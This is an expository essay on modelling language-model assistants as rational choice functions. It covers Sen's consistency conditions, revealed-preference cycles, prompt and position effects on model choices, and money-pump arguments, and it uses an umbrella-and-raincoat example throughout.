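# Language models as rational choice functions, and how to measure their agreement with user preferences

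## What a choice function is, and how a language model comes to be one

A choice function is a rule that takes any set of options and returns the chosen ones. Economists and social choice theorists use such rules to describe what a shopper, a voter or a committee picks, without making claims about anyone's thoughts. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to continue a prompt, now make many choices too. A car assistant picks which object to remind the driver about, a recommender picks a film, and a purchasing agent picks a product and pays for it. Such a system takes in options and returns a choice, so we can ask, as economists do, whether its choices are consistent with one another and whether they suit the person it is choosing for.

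The vocabulary is small. An *alternative*, or option, is anything the chooser could pick, and a *menu* is the set of alternatives on offer in one choice. A choice function c assigns to every non-empty menu A a non-empty subset c(A), the chosen alternatives. Behind the choices there may be a preference, a relation x ≿ y that reads "x is at least as good as y". When x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not, the preference for x is *strict*, written x ≻ y. When both hold there is *indifference*, x ~ y. A preference is a *weak order* if it is complete (for any two alternatives, at least one is at least as good as the other) and transitive (if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z). In plain words it is a ranking with ties allowed, and the groups of tied alternatives are its *indifference classes*. A chooser with a weak order returns whatever ranks highest on the menu:

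c(A) = {x in A : x ≿ y for every y in A}

Theorists call a choice function rational when one weak order accounts for all its choices in this way. We can tell whether such an order exists by checking two conditions on choices from overlapping menus. Rational choices in this sense need not be sensible. Someone who ranks keys above an umbrella in a downpour is rational if their choices from every menu follow that ranking.

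### Packing for rain

The running example comes from Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025), in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*. An assistant has to propose the most helpful protection against rain from whatever is at hand out of five objects: an umbrella, a raincoat, a jacket, a laptop and keys. The user is equally happy with the umbrella and the raincoat, likes either better than the jacket, and likes the jacket better than the laptop or the keys, which are equally useless. That is a weak order with three indifference classes:

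{umbrella, raincoat} ≻ {jacket} ≻ {laptop, keys}

Two imperfect agents try to serve this user. Agent 1 only sorts objects into useful and useless, and it puts the jacket among the useless ones. Agent 2 ranks all five objects without ties: raincoat, umbrella, jacket, laptop, keys.

| Menu | User | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella, jacket | umbrella | umbrella | umbrella |
| jacket, keys | jacket | jacket, keys | jacket |
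| raincoat, umbrella | raincoat, umbrella | raincoat, umbrella | raincoat |
| jacket, laptop, keys | jacket | jacket, laptop, keys | jacket |

Each agent follows a single weak order, so both are rational, but neither matches this user's preferences. Agent 1 has too few classes. When the umbrella and the raincoat are unavailable, it ranks the jacket and the keys equally, although the user prefers the jacket. Agent 2 has too many classes. This error looks milder, and a score that counts only the user's strict preferences misses it, but the agent will always recommend the raincoat over the umbrella to a user who likes them equally.

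Five objects make 31 non-empty menus. In an experiment on an in-car voice assistant, Karnysheva and colleagues used 40 objects that might be in the car and 23 contexts, such as destinations and weather conditions. Forty objects make more than a trillion menus in each context, though only 780 pairs. Writing down the right choice for every menu in advance is impractical, and even more so for a purchasing agent, because the products change from one search to the next. A ranking is useful because the weak order determines the choice from every menu, including those nobody anticipated. If a system's answers on pairs do not come from a ranking, even all 780 of them are a poor guide to what it will pick from a menu of eight.

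### From a menu to a recorded choice

A language model takes text and returns text. To turn it into a choice function, which takes a menu and returns a subset of it, a developer has to write a prompt template that presents the menu as a question, state the context, decide how to draw an answer from the model's probabilities, and write a parser, code that converts the reply back into an alternative. The choice function is the model together with these other parts, so changing any of them may change the choices even if the model stays the same.

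The prompt template that worked best with GPT-4 in the car experiment contained the context, the names of two objects, an instruction to decide which is more relevant to the context, and permission to reply "none" if neither is preferred. Gemini and Llama 2 did best with other wordings. Karnysheva and colleagues reported each model's results with its best template, so a figure for GPT-4 describes its performance with one particular prompt.

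Rewording a choice can change what a language model prefers, even when the options stay the same. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and estimated each model's risk aversion from its choices. They repeated this with two other wordings for seven of the models. The estimate for Gemma 4 (31B) stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. The estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 with the original prompt to 0.0002 when a compact table replaced the sentences, so an investor using that model would have received either cautious or nearly risk-neutral advice, depending on the layout.

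The template must also put the options in some order, and it usually labels them. A *position effect* is a change in the answer caused only by the order or labels. On questions with a right answer, this effect has shrunk a great deal. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) moved the correct answer to each exam question through slots A to D and recorded the largest gap in accuracy between slots. In one set-up, the accuracy of the small Qwen3-1.7B fell by 56.9 percentage points when the correct answer moved from A to B. GPT-5.2's gap averaged 4.4 points over four set-ups, and "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, showed almost no position effect.

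Preferences are a harder case because, when two options are about equally good, there is no correct answer to counteract the effect of position. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair of portfolios twice, with the positions swapped, and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This happened in 0 of 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons where higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 per cent where the two portfolios were equal on the model's own estimated utility. Asking for reasoning increased the position effect in all four small models they tried, and reversed its direction in one. Neither paper tested large thinking models on preferences between nearly equal options, so it is unknown whether the immunity to position effects that these models show on exam questions extends to such preferences.

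When a language model does the shopping, a product's position on the page can affect its sales. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) put eight products on a simulated web page, in two rows of four, and randomised positions, prices and ratings. Their estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would buy a product in the top left corner about nine times as often as an otherwise identical one in the bottom right. The ratio is about two and a half for Claude Sonnet 4 and close to one for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Gemini strongly favoured some of the middle columns over others. Telling the agent to ignore position had little effect. After an update, Gemini switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top row, which would have suddenly changed demand for a seller's product. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may behave better, but the switch shows that a measurement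 of a model's choices may not hold after an update.

The order of the options and their labels affect a model's choice separately, but most templates always put A first, which makes the two effects hard to distinguish. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that the letter matters more than the position, and that the favoured letter differs by model. On the same kind of balanced test, LLaMA-30B leaned towards A and GPT-3.5-Turbo towards C, so no single ordering is neutral for every model. The usual remedy is to ask the question with the options in each order and compare the answers.

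Next comes the draw. At each step a model gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary a score u, and the standard rule turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the reply is. If "umbrella" scores one unit above "raincoat" and these are the only two options, then at temperature 1 the model replies "umbrella" about 73 per cent of the time. As τ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the highest-scoring option approaches 1, so repeating the same call should return the same answer.

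In practice, the same prompt does not always produce the same top token. A server processes many users' prompts together in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which changes their last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of the randomness in AI agents to servers whose output for one request depends on which other requests share the batch. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model through 32,640 next-token decisions, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of them, all among the 4 per cent of decisions where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. A second run alone changed nothing. Batching is therefore a risk for near-ties, such as umbrella against raincoat, but not for clear preferences. Long answers are more likely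 to change than short ones, because one different token early on can alter everything after it. More than half of the model's written solutions to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between the two settings.

Last, the parser has to find an alternative in the reply, and sometimes the reply contains none. When Karnysheva and colleagues asked two 2023 models to rank all 40 objects in one list, GPT-4 returned a usable list in 7 of 23 contexts and Llama 2 in none. Buchanan and Foster measured the total probability that models assign to the permitted labels. It exceeded 99 per cent in eight of their twelve models but was only 76 per cent for Llama 3.1 (70B). Some of the remainder is due to formatting rather than confusion, since a model that often formats its text may put an asterisk before the letter. Templates can also cause failures. In the mathematics tests of *Programs-of-Layers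 in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), the prompt showed the word ANSWER as a placeholder for the result, and models sometimes copied the placeholder.

A strict parser can also make a model's choices look less consistent than they are. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models exam questions in twelve wordings. With the usual mechanical scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across wordings. This fell to 0.005 when a second language model judged whether the meaning of each reply was correct. Some of the sensitivity to wording reported in older studies therefore comes from the scoring method. Formatting is unlikely, however, to explain the whole change in attitude to risk that Buchanan and Foster found in Llama 3.1 (8B). They read the scores of the label tokens directly, and those labels received at least 90 per cent of the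 probability in every wording.

### One answer where two are equally good

A choice function may return both the umbrella and the raincoat. If the prompt demands "A or B only", the recorded choice will be a single object whatever the model's scores are, and readers will see a strict preference where the user, and perhaps the model, has none.

One solution is to let the model answer that it is indifferent. Karnysheva and colleagues allow four outcomes for a query about x and y: x, y, a symbol for "indifferent", and a symbol for "not valid". They ask the question in both orders and count x as at least as good as y if either reply is x or "indifferent". If the model replies "umbrella" both times, it strictly prefers the umbrella. If it replies "umbrella" in one order and "raincoat" in the other, it is indifferent, and if both replies are invalid, the pair has no relation. The rule is sensible,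 but a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent between everything. Buchanan and Foster's figures suggest that a reversal often marks a near-tie, though the 14 per cent on ordinary trade-offs shows that a reversal does not prove one.

Offering the extra answer also has drawbacks. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, between 48 and 100 per cent of replies were one of these two, which a forced choice would have hidden. But when the same replies were available in concrete dilemmas, some models used them nearly every time, leaving almost no choices to study. "Depends" also differs from a tie. A user who wants the umbrella in light rain and the raincoat in wind has a preference in each case, but may answer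 "Depends" because the question doesn't specify the weather.

Models differ in how often they answer "uncertain" when they have that option. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes questions on whether an item is among a person's top few when ties leave the answer undetermined. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63 per cent of the time, and Gemini never did. Without that option, nearly all the "uncertain" answers became "yes" instead of splitting evenly between "yes" and "no", so forcing a choice can bias the recorded answers as well as add noise.

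### Consistency, agreement and the model's own preferences

Three questions about such a chooser are easy to confuse: whether its choices are consistent with one another, whether they match what a given user wants, and whether the model has preferences of its own.

A system can be consistent without agreeing with the user. A program that always chooses the alphabetically first object is consistent, but in the rain it will choose a jacket over an umbrella even if the user prefers the umbrella. An assistant could also agree with the user on nearly every pair and still be inconsistent, for example by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Only complete agreement with a user whose preferences form a weak order guarantees both. Testing for consistency requires only the system's choices, while testing for agreement also requires the user's ranking.

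Whether the model has preferences of its own depends on what "preference" means. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model carry out the task it picked. They found stable leanings, for instance towards shorter versions of tedious jobs. They define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, in order to leave aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Choices are the right evidence for preferences in that sense. But if having a preference requires that the outcome matter to the one who has it, even an orderly record of choices cannot settle the question, because the alphabetical program has an orderly record too.

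The templates add to the confusion because they contain different questions. The question in the car assistant's prompt is which object is more relevant to a context, in Buchanan and Foster's it is which portfolio "you prefer", and in the shopping agent's it is what would suit a typical person. A model's answer to one of these questions is weak evidence of how it would answer the others.

Still, a model's leanings matter to a user even if nobody knows what to call them. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes agents that act for consumers but reflect their preferences imperfectly, and a mismatch can easily appear when an instruction leaves something open. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were risk-averse when the prompt didn't mention risk, but the strength of the aversion varied almost fourfold. A client who forgets to mention risk gets the default risk aversion of whichever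 model the adviser runs on, and can compare the resulting portfolio with the one they would have picked.

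## Contraction and expansion consistency, and the theorem that ties them to a ranking

A tester cannot observe a ranking directly, so they have to judge whether a system follows one by checking whether its choices from different menus are consistent with each other. Suppose an assistant recommends the umbrella from a menu of umbrella, jacket and keys. If it follows a ranking, it will still recommend the umbrella when the keys are removed, because it ranks nothing on the shorter menu higher. Around 1970, the economist Amartya Sen gave Greek letters to three consistency conditions of this kind.

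- *Contraction consistency*, or α: if x ∈ c(B) and x ∈ A ⊆ B, then x ∈ c(A). Whatever the chooser picks from a menu, it still picks when other options disappear.
- *Expansion consistency*, or β: if x and y are both in c(A), A ⊆ B and y ∈ c(B), then x ∈ c(B). If two options tie for the top of a small menu, any larger menu's choice contains both or neither.
- The *union condition*, or γ: if x ∈ c(A) and x ∈ c(B), then x ∈ c(A ∪ B). An option that wins on each of two menus also wins when someone combines them.

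The names of these conditions vary from paper to paper. In *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, Border (2012) traces α to John Nash, who used it in his theory of bargaining under the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and to Herman Chernoff, who proposed it for statistical decisions. The same phrase often refers to odds invariance, a different condition that concerns choice probabilities. In Hervé Moulin's survey *Choice functions over a finite set* (1985), "expansion" means γ, not β.

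Three assistants that recommend protection against rain show how the conditions can fail. All three return the umbrella and the raincoat from the full menu, so testing only that menu would not distinguish them.

| Menu | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella, raincoat | umbrella | both | both |
| umbrella, jacket | umbrella | umbrella | both |
| raincoat, jacket | raincoat | both | both |
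| all three | umbrella, raincoat | umbrella, raincoat | umbrella, raincoat |
| Conditions broken | α | β | β and γ |

Assistant A recommends both the raincoat and the umbrella when the jacket is on the menu, but drops the raincoat when the jacket is removed. This violates only α. Assistant B recommends both the raincoat and the jacket when they are the only options, but on the full menu it keeps the raincoat and rejects the jacket, which violates β. Assistant C could be a program with room on the screen for only two recommendations. It recommends the jacket and its rival when the jacket is paired with either one, but drops the jacket when both rivals are present, which violates γ.

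Assistant C also breaks β. Any example that breaks γ must also break α or β, because α and β together imply γ. To see this, suppose the chooser picks x from both A and B, and let y be anything it picks from A ∪ B. If y is in A, then by α the chooser also picks y from A. Since it picks both x and y from A, and picks y from A ∪ B, by β it must pick x from A ∪ B too. The same argument works if y is in B.

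### The theorem and its proof

A choice function on all menus of a finite set satisfies α and β exactly when it is rational, meaning that it chooses the best options in every menu according to a single weak order ≿. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) presents this as one of the two fundamental results on choice that economics students prove in the first year of a PhD. A short proof follows.

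Suppose a chooser follows a weak order ≿. If x is at least as good as everything on B, it is at least as good as everything on any smaller menu A drawn from B that contains x, so α holds. For β, suppose x and y are both top of A, and y is also top of the larger menu B. Then x ≿ y, and y ≿ z for every z on B. Transitivity gives x ≿ z for every z on B, so x is also top of B, and β holds.

For the other direction, we assume only α and β and construct the ranking. We write x ≿ y when the chooser picks x from the pair {x, y}, alone or together with y. This relation is complete because the chooser always picks at least one option.

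To show that ≿ is transitive, suppose x ≿ y and y ≿ z. If the choice from {x, y, z} contains y, then by α the chooser also picks y from {x, y}. The chooser picks x from that pair too, because x ≿ y, so by β the choice from {x, y, z} contains x. If the choice from {x, y, z} contains z, the same argument applied to {y, z} shows that it also contains y, and therefore x. So x is in the choice from {x, y, z} in every case, and α then gives x ∈ c({x, z}), which means x ≿ z.

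We still have to show that the chooser always picks the top of this ranking. If it picks x from a menu A, then by α it picks x from every pair {x, y} with y on A, so x ≿ y for every such y. Conversely, suppose x ≿ y for every y on A, and take any y that the chooser picks from A. By α it picks y from {x, y}. It also picks x from that pair, because x ≿ y, so by β it picks x from A.

As Border and Dean point out, the theorem still holds if the chooser has faced every pair and every triple but only some of the larger menus. The triples are necessary because without them the pairwise choices could form a cycle.

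Kenneth Arrow had described the same choice functions in 1959 with a single condition, which Junnan He (2012), in *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem*, restates:

if A ⊆ B and A ∩ c(B) is not empty, then c(A) = A ∩ c(B).

Under Arrow's equation, when a menu shrinks and at least one winner remains, the winners on the smaller menu are exactly the old winners still on it. This is equivalent to Sen's conditions α and β together. By α, every remaining winner still wins. By β, no other option x can win, because x would tie with a remaining winner y on the small menu, and since y also wins on the large menu, x would have won there too. Conversely, Arrow's equation implies α immediately, and it implies β because any option that ties with a remaining winner on the small menu must also have won on the large one.

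A third version is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If a chooser picks x from a menu that contains y, it never picks y while rejecting x from a menu that contains both. Paul Samuelson introduced the axiom in 1938 for shoppers who choose a bundle of goods within a budget. *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009) describes his aim as removing the last traces of utility from the theory of demand and starting from purchases alone. When choices from all menus are recorded, the same choosers satisfy the weak axiom, Arrow's condition, and the pair α and β. When some menus are missing, a chooser can satisfy one of these conditions but not another.

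### What pairwise comparison gives without β

Developers often have a system compare options two at a time and then keep whichever option loses to no other. The conditions that describe this procedure are α and γ. On a finite set, as Moulin's survey reports, a chooser satisfies both exactly when

c(A) = {x in A : x ∈ c({x, y}) for every y in A}.

If the chooser picks x from A, then by α it also picks x from every pair in A that contains x. If it picks x from every such pair, then we can apply γ repeatedly, adding one pair at a time, to show that x is among its picks from A. The converse is just as easy to check. *Theory Choice_Functions*, a collection of proofs for the Isabelle proof assistant, contains machine-checked versions of this result. According to a comment there, the relation behind the choices need not be transitive.

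Assistant B, for example, treats umbrella and raincoat as equal, and raincoat and jacket as equal, but prefers the umbrella to the jacket. We would expect this pattern from a chooser that notices large differences but misses small ones. Border gives the example of sugar in coffee, where he may be indifferent between n and n + 1 micrograms for every n, but not between one microgram and ten million. A language model can produce the same pattern if its developer counts order reversals as ties, because two differences may each be small enough to count as a tie while their sum is large enough to count as a preference.

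Without β, strict preferences can fail to be transitive too. Suppose a purchasing agent prefers product x to y and y to z, but treats x and z as equal. When it compares all three in pairs, it returns only x, since y loses to x and z loses to y. But if x and y appear on one page and z on the next, the agent first keeps x, then compares x with z and returns both. The choice depends on where the page breaks fall. Charles Plott's *path independence* rules this out by requiring that splitting a menu into parts, choosing from each part and then choosing among the winners give the same result as choosing from the whole. A chooser with a weak order always satisfies this condition, so a developer can give such a system 40 objects in batches of eight, and the grouping won't affect the final choice.

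A chooser that satisfies α and γ cannot prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, because every option in {x, y, z} would then lose to another and the choice would be empty. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) shows more generally that when every finite menu is available, a relation can generate choices exactly when its strict part has no cycles. α and γ do not guarantee that the relation is transitive, but adding β does.

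### Choosers that return one option

Most prompts ask a language model for a single answer, which simplifies the theory. Since β applies only when two different options are chosen from the same menu, it holds automatically for a chooser that always returns exactly one. The theorem then needs only α, and the ranking has no ties because every pair has one winner. For such a chooser, α requires that it make the same pick again when other options are removed from the menu, which is easy to test.

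This simplification can make a consistent user look inconsistent, because a single answer can hide a tie. A user who likes the umbrella and the raincoat equally might name the raincoat when the menu is umbrella, raincoat and keys, and the umbrella when the keys are gone. Both answers are among the user's best options, yet a test of α on the recorded answers counts a violation. Dean gives the example of choosing a screwdriver when he doesn't care whether the handle is red or blue. It seems harsh, he argues, to call him irrational for taking red on one occasion and blue on another.

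Dean notes that if we allow ties freely, we can explain any list of single picks by supposing that the chooser is indifferent between all the options. No such data could refute a hypothesis that allows ties, whereas a hypothesis that rules them out is too strict for choosers who have them. A violation of α in single answers therefore shows only that the system does not follow a strict ranking. To learn whether it also fails to follow a ranking with ties, the tester needs other evidence about which options are tied.

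Economists get such evidence from prices. If a shopper buys a bundle when another is cheaper, and we assume that a small improvement on any bundle always exists, the shopper must strictly prefer the one they bought. Otherwise they could have used the money saved to get something slightly better than the cheaper bundle. Objects in a car have no prices, so the car assistant needs another method. Border suggests asking the chooser to eliminate what it would not choose and treating everything left as the choice. Answers to a repeated question are harder to interpret. Border imagines having a burrito at a cafeteria on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. Someone who pools the days will record a three-way tie, but these could equally be three separate choices, each made for its own reason. Repeated calls to a language model raise the same problem, and some of the variation between them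 is also random.

### Reading the relation off the choices

Karnysheva and colleagues define rationality a little differently. They write x ≿_c y when the choice function c picks x from at least one menu that also contains y, and they call c rational whenever this relation is complete and transitive. The definition looks like the theorem's condition, but it admits choice functions that no ranking can produce. Consider

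c({x, y}) = {x}, c({x, z}) = {x}, c({y, z}) = {y}, c({x, y, z}) = {y}.

The pair {x, y} gives x ≿_c y and the full menu gives y ≿_c x, so x and y are tied. Both are at least as good as z, and c never picks z when anything else is available, so the relation is {x, y} ≻ {z}. This is a weak order with two indifference classes, so c is rational by the definition.

However, a chooser who followed that order would return both x and y from {x, y}, and c returns only x. No other weak order works either. The choice from {x, y} requires x to rank strictly above y, and the choice from {x, y, z} requires the reverse. The violation of α is plain: y wins on the full menu and loses to x once z leaves. If x is the umbrella, y the jacket and z the keys, this is an assistant that recommends the umbrella over the jacket until someone adds a set of keys. (It breaks γ as well, since the umbrella beats each rival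 separately and loses to them together.)

The definition is weak because one favourable menu is enough to establish x ≿_c y, and contrary choices on other menus only turn the preference into a tie. It becomes easier to satisfy as the number of menus grows. With the 40 objects of the car experiment, any two objects appear together on 2³⁸ menus, about 275 billion. A program that picked one object at random from every menu would almost certainly choose each member of every pair at least once while the other was present. All the objects would then be tied, which is a weak order, so the random program would count as rational.

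The definition must also require the choices to follow the relation, so that for every menu A, c(A) equals the set of x in A with x ≿_c y for every y in A. One direction holds by construction, because any x that c picks from A has x ≿_c y for every y in A. The other direction, which Border calls the V-axiom, requires c to choose every option that stands in this relation to everything on the menu. The counterexample violates the V-axiom because y stands in this relation to everything on {x, y}, but c leaves it out. *Theory Choice_Functions* includes a checked proof that the V-axiom, together with a complete and transitive relation, is equivalent to a restatement of the weak axiom, so with this addition the definition agrees with the theorem.

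This omission does not affect the choice functions that Karnysheva and colleagues build by scoring. Those functions score each object and return the highest scorers on the menu, so the choices follow a weak order whatever the scores are. But the omission matters to someone who uses the definition to test a system they did not build.

### When only some menus are on record

At one call per second, testing all 1.1 trillion menus of the 40 car objects would take about 35,000 years. The 780 pairs and 9,880 triples would take three hours, and if α and β held on all of them, the proof above would give a ranking that explains every choice from those menus. But this would leave larger menus untested, including nearly 77 million menus of eight, and a model that answers each menu afresh may behave differently on long lists.

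Border distinguishes two uses of the theory. Theorists who design voting procedures know the rule and can examine what it does on every possible menu. Economists who study shoppers observe only a limited number of purchases, made from budgets the economists did not choose. Both situations arise with language models. A developer whose code sorts the options once and then always returns the highest-ranked one available can prove α and β from the code. A tester who sends menus to a model and records the replies is in the economist's position, and α and β are the wrong conditions for that tester to rely on.

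α and β can miss inconsistent choices because they compare two menus only when one contains the other. Suppose a model picks the umbrella from {umbrella, jacket, keys} and the jacket from {umbrella, jacket, laptop}. No ranking explains both choices, but they violate neither α nor β because neither menu contains the other. They do violate the weak axiom, because both menus offer the umbrella and the jacket and the model picks a different one each time.

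The weak axiom, too, can miss a longer cycle. In Dean's example, the chooser faces three pairs and picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. No menu contains another, and no two options are each chosen over the other, so all the conditions so far hold even though no ranking fits the choices. If the tester had also recorded a choice from {x, y, z}, α would have failed whichever option was chosen, because every option loses to another in some pair. Bossert and Suzumura recount that when shoppers choose between quantities of two goods, the weak axiom does exclude longer cycles, but that David Gale showed in 1960 that it does not when there are more than two goods.

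Marcel Richter gave the right condition for an arbitrary collection of menus in 1966. Write x R y if the chooser picked x from some recorded menu that contained y, and x P y if, on such a menu, it also rejected y. The choices on record come from some weak order exactly when there is no *revealed cycle*

x₁ R x₂ R … R xₙ P x₁,

that is, no loop in which at least one step is strict. Economists know versions of this condition as the congruence axiom and the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Loops without a strict step are harmless, since they only show that the options in them are tied.

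It is easy to see that a revealed cycle rules out a ranking. Each R step means "at least as good", so x₁ would have to be at least as good as xₙ, while the last step makes xₙ strictly better than x₁. For a finite set of options the converse has a constructive proof, which doubles as a procedure for finding the ranking:

1. Put two options in the same class if a chain of R steps leads from each to the other.
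2. Arrange the classes in a line so that every remaining R step points downwards. A loop of classes cannot get in the way, because step 1 would have merged them.
3. Check any recorded menu. A chosen option has an R step to everything on the menu, so nothing there stands in a higher class. For each rejected option y there is a chosen x with x P y. If a chain led back from y to x there would be a revealed cycle, so x stands in a strictly higher class than y.

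The chosen options are therefore exactly the highest-ranked ones on every recorded menu. For infinite sets, the argument needs a theorem about extending incomplete relations to complete ones. Edward Szpilrajn proved it for transitive relations in 1930. According to Bossert and Suzumura, Kotaro Suzumura showed in 1976 that the relation doesn't have to be transitive. It only has to exclude loops with a strict step, and no weaker condition is enough.

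Such a loop can also cost money. Bossert and Suzumura retell Howard Raiffa's story of a Mr Jones who prefers property A to B, B to C and C to A. He holds the deed to A and pays a small premium to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. He then owns A again, but has paid three premiums. A purchasing agent with preferences like these could lose a customer's money in the same way if it could exchange goods on the customer's behalf.

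Some economists have tried to specify which menus a tester needs for the weak axiom to be enough. Junnan He shows that the tester can use a collection of menus instead of all pairs and triples, provided that the chooser picks every option from at least one menu in the collection and the tester has tested every union of up to three of those menus. In one of his examples, five menus suffice for four options, compared with ten pairs and triples. But whether a collection qualifies depends on what the chooser picks, so the tester can't be sure of it in advance. Checking for revealed cycles has no such requirement and works with whatever menus are on record.

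When the record contains only single answers and the tester assumes there are no ties, the condition simplifies to having no loops among different options. The warning about hidden ties applies here too, because an assistant that breaks ties at random among three equally good umbrellas can easily produce a loop.

How much a pass means depends on how much the menus overlap. If a tester divides the 40 objects into 20 separate pairs and asks about each pair once, no cycle can appear, even if the system chooses by tossing a coin. More overlap gives cycles more chances to appear, but the recorded choices will usually still fit several rankings. If no chain of choices connects the laptop with the keys, the tester can rank either above the other or tie them, and has no basis for predicting which one the model will recommend when a user has only those two in the car.

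## When breaking the consistency conditions is reasonable

Mr Jones, who traded his deed in a circle and paid three premiums to get it back, is the usual example in arguments for consistency. Philosophers call this a *money-pump argument*, which says that if someone's preferences would lead them to pay for a thing they could have kept for free, something is wrong with those preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) adds a condition that makes the argument harder to make. The chooser must know every offer in advance, since anyone can lose money to a dealer who knows more than they do.

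The original story fails this condition. Jones prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and he starts with A. If he knows which swaps he will be offered, he can see that once he holds B he will pay to swap it for A. Accepting B would therefore leave him with A and three premiums poorer, and he would rather stop at C. So he swaps A for C, refuses to swap C for B, and never pays to get A back.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a sequence of offers that catches even a chooser who looks ahead:

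1. Jones, holding A, can pay a small fee to keep A and end the dealing.
2. If he declines, the dealer offers him B in exchange for A.
3. If he declines again, the dealer offers him C in exchange for A, and there are no more offers.

Jones reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C because he prefers it to A. If he declined B, he would therefore end up with C, which he likes less, so he would take B. If he declined to pay the fee, he would therefore end up with B, and he prefers A minus the fee to B. So he pays the fee, although he could have kept A without paying by declining all three offers.

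### What the argument assumes

Jones pays only if he prefers A to B by enough that he would still prefer A after paying a small fee. But a person might care only about money that comes in indivisible coins, and even one coin might be too much to pay. Gustafsson answers that the dealer can then ask the person to accept a small chance of having to pay a coin.

The argument also assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force someone into a foolish choice in one possible situation. One could object that hardly anyone meets such a dealer, but Gustafsson replies that whether people are rational shouldn't depend on the situation they happen to be in. This reply is persuasive if we want to know whether the preferences make sense. A developer who wants to know how much a purchasing agent will lose still needs to know how often it will meet sellers who can exploit it.

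The most disputed premise is that Jones should consider only what he can still get, so that at the last offer he compares A with C and ignores how he got there. Defenders of *resolute choice* think he could plan at the start to decline all three offers and then stick to the plan. Gustafsson asks how he would do this. If Jones declines C while still preferring it to A, he acts against his own preference. If he stops preferring C, he has given up his cyclic preferences, as the argument said he should. If he cares about the plan for its own sake, he is letting a past decision outweigh everything he can still affect.

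These replies are strong when the chooser is a person. But a developer can write a rule into an agent's code that blocks any payment for something the customer already has. The rule protects the customer's money even though the agent's preferences remain circular. Gustafsson would call this a different decision problem, with an extra option at the start, like Odysseus's option to have himself tied to the mast.

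### Ties, and options that are hard to compare

So far the argument only covers cycles of strict preference. Assistant B, whose ties are not transitive, has no such cycle. Gustafsson shows how to make one by adding small defects. If Assistant B prefers the umbrella to the jacket, it should also prefer a slightly scratched umbrella to the jacket. If a tie breaks when one side gets worse, it prefers the raincoat to the scratched umbrella, and will still do so if the raincoat has a tiny stain. For the same reason it prefers the jacket to the stained raincoat. The result is a cycle:

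jacket ≻ stained raincoat ≻ scratched umbrella ≻ jacket

This only works if a small defect breaks a tie, and in some familiar cases it doesn't. Gustafsson discusses a free trip to Austin, a free trip to Boston, and the same Boston trip for a dollar. A traveller may have no preference between the two free trips, and still have none when Boston costs a dollar, because a dollar is too little to settle a comparison between two such different cities. But the traveller would still prefer the free Boston trip to the one that costs a dollar.

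| Menu | Acceptable choices |
|---|---|
| Austin, Boston | both |
| Austin, Boston for $1 | both |
| Boston, Boston for $1 | Boston |
| all three | Austin, Boston |

These choices satisfy α but not β. When the menu has only Austin and the one-dollar trip, both are acceptable, but on the full menu only Austin still is. Assistant B's choices have the same pattern, with Austin corresponding to the raincoat, free Boston to the umbrella and the one-dollar trip to the jacket. So a chooser who breaks β in this way may be missing small differences, or may have *incomplete* preferences, meaning that for some pairs they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good.

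Economists long assumed that choices could not reveal such gaps. In *Indifference or indecisiveness*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) challenged this view with a theory of choice based on a weaker version of the weak axiom, in which an observer may be able to tell indecisiveness from indifference. If Austin and the one-dollar trip were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so free Boston would rule out both. It rules out only one, so they can't be equally good.

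The case against incomplete preferences is weaker than the case against cycles. A dealer could try to take money from the traveller by swapping the free Boston trip for the Austin trip, and then the Austin trip for the Boston trip at a dollar. The traveller has no preference against either swap, but nothing compels them to accept. Gustafsson constructs a longer sequence in which they do have to pay, assuming that a rational person avoids any step that could leave them worse off and couldn't leave them better off. He acknowledges that his argument would fail if rationality required people to keep to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. A traveller who follows that rule can plan never to end up with the one-dollar trip. Gustafsson replies that once the free Boston trip is gone, the traveller has no reason left to care about the plan. But they can keep to it without acting against any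 preference, whereas Jones would have to turn down something he prefers.

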